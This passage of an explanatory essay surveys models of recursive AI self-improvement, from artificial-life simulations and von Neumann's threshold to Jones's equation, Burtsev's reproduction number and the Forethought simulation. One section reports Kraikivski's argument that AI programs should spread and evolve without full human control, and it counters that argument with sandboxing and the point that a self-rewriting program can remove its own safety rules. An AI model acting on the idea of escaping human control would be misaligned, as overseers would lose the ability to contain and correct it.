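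Later systems did pass the test. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* reported unbounded dynamics in a system called Geb, but still described making the test more rigorous as an important open problem. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of toy models until they passed, and found the success so underwhelming that he thought open-ended evolution must require something more. The statistics measure how many types appear and how long they last, so a world could score well by endlessly producing long-lasting variants that can't do anything harder than their predecessors could.

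### Why the novelty runs out

One explanation is that the set of rewarded functions was fixed. In the line of descent that Lenski and colleagues traced, the programs performed all nine rewarded functions from step 306 onwards. Later mutations could make copying more efficient, but there was no reward for a tenth function. Ray had made a similar criticism of simulations in which the researcher defines the genes and the measure of success in advance, calling them "dead ended".

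A fixed environment is another possible cause. Ray addressed this by letting programs become part of each other's environment, so that every new parasite creates an opportunity for a resistant host. One of his experiments, run with evolution switched off, gives this some support. He put self-copying programs of 20 different sizes together, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's own.

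Interaction does not seem to be enough to sustain novelty, however. Tierra had no list of tasks, yet much larger programs had not replaced those of 400 to 800 instructions by the end of Ray's longest runs. Echo's agents also interact constantly. Bedau and colleagues concluded only that these systems lack whatever keeps novelty growing in the biosphere. They mentioned that a lack of space and time probably limits activity in bacteria grown in a laboratory vessel, and a simulation's fixed block of memory could have the same effect.

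Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, quote an early prediction that artificial organisms would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years and evolve extremely rapidly. They write that thirty years later, researchers still study similar questions but make more modest predictions.

AI agents that rewrite their own code also face the problem of the fixed reward. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria. They also describe a 2026 system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This could remove the ceiling that a fixed test imposes. But a rising score would then no longer show by itself that the agents have become more capable, since the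 evaluators may have become easier to satisfy.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Factory machines make things simpler than themselves, but living organisms have produced more complex descendants. To explain this difference, von Neumann proposed a critical size below which machines can build only simpler machines.

His design for a machine above the threshold has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. Reproduction takes three steps:

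1. The copier duplicates the tape.
2. The constructor follows one copy of the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The controller attaches the other copy of the tape to the new machine and releases it.

The machine follows the instructions on the tape and also copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever.

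The same design permits evolution. Suppose the machine has an extra part that does some other job, and the tape describes that part too. An error in the part's description changes what the offspring can do, and its own offspring inherit the change, whereas an error in the description of the constructor or copier usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann's design shows that self-reproduction without loss of complexity is logically possible. It doesn't give a number for the threshold, and he never defined complexity precisely. The threshold also depends on how much the surroundings provide. Avida's first program needed only 15 instructions to copy itself because the virtual computer did the rest.

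Every self-copying program in Tierra and Avida is above the threshold in this sense. Some of their descendants became more complex, but neither world produced runaway growth, so the ability to reproduce is not enough to cause it. Von Neumann allowed for this when he wrote that the process could become explosive only "if properly arranged".

### The introspection conjecture

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for recursive self-improvement, based on introspection instead of reproduction. They use "introspection" to mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation. Their program reads its own source code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor, which can repeat the process.

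The conjecture is that a system can keep modifying itself recursively, without human help, only if it starts with this ability. Below the threshold, improvement would tend to level off or reverse.

Some of the supporting mathematics is proved. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from 1938, guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code, so a self-simulating program is possible. Within their formal model, Zhang and colleagues also prove that:

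- an introspective program of the right form can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications
- any finite, self-contained program with complete, directed control over its own modification must contain a description of itself and a means of interpreting it
- no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement.

The first result covers what a program can reach, not whether it improves, since "any other program" includes worse ones. The finite series of steps can also be impractically long. In one of the supporting proofs, the program tries every possible string of code in order of length. Reaching a binary string of 100 digits this way could take about 2.5 × 10^30 steps.

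Nobody has proved that real AI systems face such a threshold. The second result covers programs that can turn themselves into anything, but a system might improve for a long time while changing only some of its parts. Biological evolution also fits the broader idea poorly. Organisms carry a description of themselves in their DNA, as von Neumann's design requires, but most do not simulate their own operation and plan changes to it. Instead, selection by the environment determines which changes persist. The conjecture could still hold for a single system that has to judge its own changes.

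Zhang and colleagues find only limited introspection in current language models. In one experiment they review, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour could, but a study of 21 models found no such privileged access. They also note that self-improvement loops often level off after a few rounds. This fits the conjecture but is weak evidence for it because, as they point out, the loops may also level off because training on earlier models' text reduces variety.

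The conjecture is hard to test because it provides no scale for measuring introspection. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether crossing the threshold would bring sudden or gradual change, and a simulation would need such a scale to tell the two apart.

### Whether the programs need freedom to spread

Kraikivski argued that AI will show steady growth in intelligence only if people let programs replicate, spread and gain new functions without full human control. He thought that economic and security concerns had led people to design computers to prevent this. He wanted no limits on how fast the programs could evolve.

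Ray raised a safety objection in 1991, warning that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could be difficult to eradicate because they would keep changing. The formal results on introspection give another reason for caution, since a program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any safety rule in that code. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the limits must lie outside what the program can change.

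Ray's solution was to run evolution only inside a virtual computer. The evolving programs are just data to the real machine, and he considered them no more dangerous than a text file. That comparison holds only if the programs have no instructions that act on anything outside their virtual memory. It would not apply to an AI agent with internet access or permission to run commands on a real computer.

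A sealed world is also better for studying Kraikivski's question of how capability grows, because researchers can repeat runs, keep complete records and change one condition at a time. Lenski and colleagues could show that intermediate rewards mattered because they ran 50 populations with them and 50 without. If programs spread freely, researchers would have only one uncontrolled history, and they couldn't separate the effect of a growth rule from the effect of the computers the programs happened to reach.

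If evolution levels off in a sealed world, the cause may be the small memory or the short list of tasks. Researchers can check this by enlarging the memory, adding tasks or letting the tasks change, without releasing the programs.

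## Rising difficulty and delay in the improvement loop

In Avida, better programs never made evolution run faster. In AI research, better systems might speed up progress, because they can help design their successors. But each improvement also uses up an easier idea and leaves harder ones. Feedback compounds if a gain speeds up later research by more than it raises the difficulty, and fades if it doesn't. Delay also slows the loop, because a gain helps only once a working successor can use it.

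### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the contest between these effects as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a commentary on his book, writes as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to it.

Suppose a system with a starting intelligence of 1 always puts effort equal to a tenth of its intelligence into improving itself. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches 7.4 after 20 units of time. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, as Sebastian Benthall assumes in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, it cancels the growth in effort, so intelligence rises by a constant 0.1 per unit of time and reaches 3 over the same period.

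Other assumptions about recalcitrance give every curve in between and beyond. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, intelligence reaches 4 after 20 units of time. If it falls with the square root, intelligence becomes infinite after the same 20 units. In general, recalcitrance that grows as the pth power of intelligence gives the power law with r = 1 − p. Bostrom's ratio therefore helps organise the question, but how intelligence grows depends on p.

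Benthall offers two reasons to expect p to be positive. The first is that a system will probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. The second concerns prediction, which he considers part of any kind of intelligence. An agent can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without learning from data, and collecting data depends on the outside world. He concludes that an agent can't achieve an explosion just by changing its own code.

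The weak point of Benthall's argument is that it doesn't establish how far away the limit is. A program that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows could improve enormously before recalcitrance became a problem. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that buys hardware and runs experiments, as AI companies do.

### Duplicated effort and rising difficulty

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that separates rising difficulty from another drag on research, duplicated effort. In Ord's notation it is

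dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one.

The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41 per cent faster, because they repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β measures rising difficulty. With a fixed number of researchers, A's percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts that rate by 29 per cent. Any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential unless the workforce grows. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth.

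AI could supply its own growing workforce. Recent models let A stand for computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a unit of computing power provides. With C for computing power, AI labour is L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the power law with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower if β is greater.

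To keep the same percentage growth rate while efficiency doubles, labour has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the system needs 74 per cent more labour. Doubling efficiency provides 100 per cent more, so growth speeds up. If β is 1 instead, the system needs four times the labour but gets only twice as much, so growth slows.

Ord regards this kind of model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, not just cheaper to run. But the substitution L = CA assumes that research needs only thinking, whereas AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A shortage of experiments could make the true exponent lower than the formula suggests.

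### Burtsev's reproduction number

Jones's equation also assumes that every gain in efficiency reaches the researchers immediately and in full. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. His model covers a whole research system, including any people in it. The system's capability, x, rises as the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks falls. The scale is logarithmic, so equal increases in x correspond to equal percentage reductions in cost.

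Four quantities determine what happens to a small extra gain in x:

- The gain, a, is the proportional increase in later research productivity per unit of x, if nothing gets lost on the way. With a = 8, raising x by 0.01 could make later research 8 per cent more productive.
- The transmitted share, χ, is the fraction of this increase that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. If χ is 0.5, the increase is 4 per cent, and the realised gain, χa, is 4.
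- The difficulty, σ, is the proportional fall in the productivity of direct research per unit of x. With σ = 2, raising x by 0.01 makes further progress 2 per cent harder.
- The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement comes back as higher research productivity.

The transmitted share, χ, doesn't measure how autonomous the AI is. It can be high in a laboratory full of people if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, and it is low in a fully autonomous system if most of the system's work fails evaluation.

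Burtsev combines the terms into a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

In the example, R is 4/2, or 2. R works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, an extra gain leads to further gains that outweigh the added difficulty, so the lead over the original path widens. If R is below 1, the lead shrinks.

Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case. If x is the logarithm of A and nothing gets lost, the realised gain is λ and the difficulty is β, so R = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is.

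### How rising difficulty ends amplification

In Jones's equation, λ and β are constants, so a loop that amplifies at the start keeps amplifying forever. Burtsev lets difficulty grow as the system approaches the frontier of its research paradigm, the most it could achieve with the current approach. He sets today's capability at x = 0 and the frontier at x = 1, and uses σ = 2/(1 − x). With a realised gain of 4, this gives R = 2(1 − x).

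| Capability x | Difficulty σ | R | Speed of progress, ignoring delay (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Progress is fastest halfway to the frontier, where amplification ends. At x = 0.75, R has fallen to 0.5, but progress is still faster than at the start.

A new architecture or theory could move the frontier. If the frontier went from 1 to 2 when the system was at x = 0.5, the difficulty would drop from 4 to 1.3 and R would jump from 1 to 3. A series of such breakthroughs could produce bursts of growth separated by slower periods, much as Kraikivski imagined. The model doesn't explain where breakthroughs come from, so it can't predict how many there would be or how long the slow periods would last.

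### The speed limit

The delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast gains can amplify. If R is 2 and τ is half a year, a gain would take half a year to lead to further gains even if researchers did their own part of the work instantly, so an extra gain could at most double every six months. In general, the growth rate of an extra gain can't exceed ln(R)/τ, which here is 1.39 per year.

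At ordinary research speeds, amplification is much slower than this. With σ = 2 and progress of 1/24 per year, Burtsev's baseline speed, his equation gives a doubling time of about 9 years for the extra gain. Research ten times as fast shortens it to 17 months, and research a hundred times as fast to a little over 7 months. Beyond that, more money or researchers can shorten the doubling time by only about another month, so speeding up amplification much further requires shortening the delay or raising R.

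Amplification is even slower when R is close to 1. At the baseline speed, a loop with R = 1.1 would take almost 90 years to double an extra gain. It would be self-amplifying by Burtsev's definition, but nobody would notice the amplification for a long time.

Like a minimum generation time, a fixed delay also rules out singular growth, as Ord notes, though growth can still be super-exponential.

### Laboratories that learn from each other

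Improvements also spread between laboratories, through publications, shared software and people who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on half of any gain to the other. If both make a gain of 1, then in the next cycle each gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 from the other's. The total of 1.2 is larger than the original gain, so the pair is self-amplifying even though neither laboratory would be on its own.

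The effect is the same if only one laboratory makes the first gain. The two laboratories have gains of 0.7 and 0.5 after one cycle, 0.74 and 0.70 after two, and 0.87 and 0.86 after three, so the total grows by 20 per cent each cycle. In isolation, the original gain would have shrunk to 0.34 after three cycles.

Transfer has to run both ways to raise the pair's reproduction number above 0.7. If one laboratory published everything and learned nothing in return, its gains would die out, and the gains it passed to the other laboratory would die out at the same rate. With equal transfer in both directions, the reproduction number passes 1 when the transfer each way exceeds 0.3. Measurements of feedback inside a single company could therefore miss an industry-wide loop.

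### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev ran the model with four values of the gain and compared the results with a baseline without feedback. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad human-level competence, at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at x = 0.8. The delay was half a year, and the transmitted share rose from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grew. The highest R in each row follows from his formula.

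| Scenario | Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the weak scenario, R is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, well before AGI. This brief episode still leaves the system permanently far ahead, because rising difficulty slows later progress but doesn't undo earlier gains.

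In the rapid scenario, the system goes from AGI to ASI in less time than the half-year delay, so improvements made after AGI can't feed back before ASI arrives. Gains made before AGI produce the whole transition, so it would be too late to start looking for a feedback loop once AGI arrives.

The dates have very little predictive value, and Burtsev doesn't offer them as forecasts. He chose the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with expert surveys. But experts presumably expect AI to help with AI research, so their forecasts already include some feedback. A baseline meant to exclude that feedback should probably have AGI arriving later. The baseline's 72-year gap would also shrink to 32 years if he had put ASI at x = 0.7 instead of 0.8.

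Another set of runs starts from the weak scenario and varies the links between research groups:

- Closed laboratories, with weak exchange and a delay of 0.3 years, take 10.4 years to reach AGI and another 6.1 to reach ASI.
- An open ecosystem, with strong exchange, 20 per cent less research effort and a delay of half a year, takes 9.8 years and another 2.8.
- Competing blocs, with 20 per cent more effort but slow and uneven exchange, take 9.0 years and another 4.5.

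The competing blocs put in 50 per cent more effort than the open ecosystem and reach AGI first, but the open ecosystem reaches ASI about ten months earlier. Burtsev changed exchange, effort and delay together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

Hardware can delay progress even if R is high. Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the weak scenario, hardware causes no delay if the supply when AGI arrives is 8 times what AGI requires. If it is only twice the requirement, ASI arrives almost 16 years after AGI instead of 12.

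The same assumptions would constrain the rapid scenario much more. Its transition would still take half a year only if, on the day AGI arrived, the world had about 89 times as much computing power as AGI requires. Faster software improvement makes it more likely that the available hardware will determine when the transition ends.

### A threshold that researchers can estimate

Burtsev had no direct measurements of a, χ or σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related threshold from quantities that are easier to estimate. They ask when acceleration in AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

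The models are built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency affects its own rate of improvement by two routes. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable models that speed up research. The strength of a route with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total effect is the sum of the routes. If the direct route has a strength of 0.5 and the steps of the other have elasticities of 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.9. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

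With some rearrangement, the condition becomes a product of three terms that must exceed 1:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency

The return to research is λ/β in Jones's notation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, so one extra point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace after that improvement also takes roughly 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by at least that much.

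The estimate of present feedback comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear speed-up from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, so the product of the three terms is 0.56. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same period.

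Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, while research depends on computing power as well as labour. If the true increase were twofold, the estimate would be only 4 per cent per point.

Other uncertainties make it more likely that feedback exceeds the threshold. Nine per cent is an average over 16 points, and feedback has probably been getting stronger. If the first 8 points had brought no benefit and the last 8 had brought all of it, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of building a model are counted. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would exceed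 it.

In a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The estimate is best read as weak evidence that feedback was below the threshold on average over this period. It can't show whether the newest models are still below it.

### Fast growth and self-amplifying growth

A loop below the threshold cannot keep growth accelerating by itself, but it can still make progress much faster. If each gain produces another 0.56 times as large in the next cycle, an initial gain of 1 is followed by gains of 0.56, 0.31, 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 2.3. The equations of Cunningham and colleagues multiply growth driven by outside inputs in the same way. At a constant 0.56, AI feedback would eventually make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. At 0.9, it would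 be ten times as fast.

Burtsev's smooth scenario makes the same point. R never exceeds 0.2, but ASI arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback. In Burtsev's model, doubling the baseline research effort doubles the speed of progress but leaves R unchanged, because difficulty and feedback both act twice as fast. If a company doubles its effort every year, its progress may accelerate even when R is zero. Conversely, a loop with R just above 1 may look like ordinary growth.

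If outside inputs stopped growing, percentage growth would decline in a system below the threshold, while growth would continue to accelerate in a system above it. Nobody has been able to observe this difference at the leading companies, because their staff and computing power have been growing two- or threefold a year. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring whether each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next, instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark curve.

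### Why an acceleration might fizzle out

A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model much more than with others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts".

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 1 unit of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 1.01. Even infinite improvement would only halve the total, so progress stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

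An experiment at METR is consistent with rising difficulty. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is suggestive at most.

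Shortages of other inputs could also weaken the loop. Research may still need human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, more high-quality data than AI can supply, or more computing power for experiments. A shortage of computing power matters less if clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

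A shortage of computing power could also limit training, because many past algorithmic advances helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10, capability can't exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. Cunningham and colleagues counter their own example by arguing that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. An AI system with fixed computing power would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

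An acceleration could also continue but remain narrow. AI might become very good at optimising code and other work that is easy to check, while improving slowly at tasks where success is harder to judge. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow faster without a similar rise in the abilities that matter to the wider economy. Local opposition and regulation could slow progress further. In the United States, at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

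METR's note says the evidence for the technical obstacles is not overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Some bottlenecks might ease as AI improves, because more capable systems earn money that pays for more computing power and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop to the technological one. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. The economic loop is likely to be slower than the one inside a laboratory, because companies have to sell products and build data centres before they can use the extra computing power.

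## Models fitted to data on AI research

Burtsev chose a few values for the strength of feedback and compared the curves they produced. A forecaster also has to judge how likely each value is. Forecasters usually do this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which they give every uncertain parameter a probability distribution and start each run with one value drawn from each distribution. The forecast probability of an event is the share of runs in which it happens.

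In most forecasting models, unlike in Kendiukhov's noisy runs, two runs with the same parameters always end the same way. The program draws new parameters for each run, so the spread of results reflects the modeller's uncertainty about those inputs. If the distributions they are drawn from are poor guesses, more runs won't improve the forecast.

### The Forethought simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts on the day an AI company fully automates its research. The company can then replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its computing power stays fixed and only its software improves. "Software" here means every source of progress except extra computing power, including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning.

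The growth rule is Jones's equation with AI labour, except that research also needs computing power for experiments. The program advances one doubling of software at a time:

1. Software doubles, and the clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
2. The program multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where r is the return to research and p measures how much extra labour helps. The next doubling is faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.
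3. The program lowers r by a fixed amount, which brings it to zero when software reaches its ceiling.

This r is a ratio, like λ/β in Jones's equation, not the exponent of the power law. Here it is multiplied by labour's share of the research input.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research at the start, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
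| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With p at 0.3, doubling the labour raises the pace of progress by 23 per cent. The distance to the ceiling is uniformly distributed. The other three parameters are log-uniform, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Under its distribution, r is above 1 in 58 per cent of runs, which is the source of the "60 per cent chance" that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

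In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. For progress within four months, the figures are 41 and 12 per cent. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent pace. Forethought attributes half of that pace to growing computing power, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model.

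### Which input drives which result

By Forethought's measure, software had been doubling every three months, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings. With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The run covers three years of progress in a little over seven months and about 4.4 years in the first twelve months. Most of the speed-up is a large jump on the first day. The pace then rises to a peak of only 1.3 times its starting level, after less than two years' worth of progress, and declines.

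The three-year result depends mainly on that jump. If the pace stayed at its starting value, fitting three years of progress into one would need an initial speed-up of at least 6. The distribution gives this a probability of 60 per cent, almost the same as the 57 per cent from the full model.

Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to reach by raising the initial speed-up. Even with a speed-up of 32, a run with the other inputs at their medians covers only about 6.6 years of progress in its first year, because r falls as software approaches its ceiling. Raising r has a far larger effect. With a speed-up of 8, ten years of progress takes about three months when r is 3.6, but the first year brings only about one year of progress when r is 0.4. In 40 per cent of runs, ten years of progress is impossible because the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away.

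Acceleration also matters more over short periods. At a constant pace, 21 per cent of runs would fit three years of progress into four months, about half the share in the full model.

### How well the data support the inputs

The evidence for the initial speed-up consists mostly of opinions. Five researchers' estimates of how much this amount of AI labour would speed up progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that means a tenfold speed-up in software. The figure rose to 28 when the researchers considered each source of gain separately. A simple calculation with the model's equation gives 15: having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some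 of the easy improvements.

The return to research has some data behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that in computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought then adjusted this figure in five steps:

- doubled it to 2.8, because better training also makes models more capable
- raised it to 4, to include improvements made after the main training run
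- lowered it to 3, because computing power for experiments would stop growing
- lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to find new algorithms for
- lowered it to 1.2, because software would be closer to its limits by the time the explosion began.

The result is close to the original estimate only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Leaving out the last two would more than double r, and leaving out the first would push it well below 1. The range from 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this sensitivity, but it covers outcomes as different as a speed-up that soon fades and a decade of progress in a few months.

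The ceiling is the least certain input. Forethought first estimated that a human brain learns with 100 to a million times less computation than the AI system's training would need. It then listed seven ways learning could be more efficient than a brain's, such as better teaching material, more practice and faster communication between copies. Multiplying the low guesses gives a further factor of about 10,000. Multiplying the high ones gives about 100 trillion, which Forethought cut to 10 billion, partly to avoid counting the same gains twice. The combined gain is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch had documented was two orders of magnitude, for GPT-2 over three years.

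Two variants of the model test other assumptions. In one, companies must use some software gains to shorten training runs so that training keeps up with research. This barely changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one then rises from 18 to 32 per cent, although Forethought also used a higher return and a more distant ceiling in that variant. All the runs hold computing power constant after full automation, so their estimates are conservative if companies keep buying chips.

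### Whether labour can replace computing power

If the supply of AI researchers grows 900-fold while computing power stays the same, each researcher can run far fewer experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When the elasticity is zero, labour and computing power are perfect complements, and more of one is useless without more of the other. They are substitutes if it is above 1, and enough labour can then make up for a shortage of experiments.

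The table shows what happens to total research input if labour grows while computing power stays fixed, assuming that both start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | 46 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 320,000 |

The second and third rows look similar after a 100-fold increase but diverge later, because even infinite labour could raise research input only about 100-fold with an elasticity of 0.87, while there is no limit with an elasticity of 1.

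Whitfill and Wu derived conditions for a software-only explosion, which depend on how easily labour can replace compute. In Jones's notation, if the two are substitutes, an explosion occurs if λ exceeds β. If their elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share must exceed β. If they are complements, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed human workforce could then cause an explosion too.

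Forethought assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With its median values (λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and a labour share of half), the return to research is 1.2. If the inputs were substitutes, the return would rise towards 2.4 as AI labour grew. If they were complements, a shortage of experiments would eventually slow the loop, however favourable the other inputs were.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company's computing power per employee rises when the price of labour relative to computing power goes up by 1 per cent. It is higher when companies can more easily substitute computing power for staff. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they obtained an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

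Whitfill and Wu then changed what counts as an input. Large models often behave differently from small ones, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, which get more expensive as those models grow. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. Whether data from the same companies and years support an explosion or rule it out therefore depends on which definition of the input is used.

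The data can't show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Once their regression controls for training computing power, most of the variation left to explain is in how many people each company employed. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

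Interviews with researchers, cited by Forethought, suggest an answer between the extremes. AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by about 40 per cent. The loss would be much larger if computing power and labour were perfect complements. But the researchers were imagining the familiar problem of a smaller budget, not a workforce that had grown 900-fold, and a moderate loss over one range doesn't show that labour can keep replacing computing power easily.

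### GATE and the economic loop

Forethought stops the supply of computing power from growing. *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, concentrates on what makes it grow. It has three connected parts:

- An AI development module turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute.
- An automation module translates effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and into the number of "digital workers" available for them.
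- A macroeconomic module turns human and AI labour into output. Part of the output goes back into AI investment, which closes the loop.

An imaginary social planner makes all the investment decisions, aiming to maximise the value of everyone's present and future consumption. By default, the planner knows exactly how much automation each investment will bring. This setup is the model's most consequential assumption, since real investors face competitors, borrowing limits and doubts about whether the technology will work.

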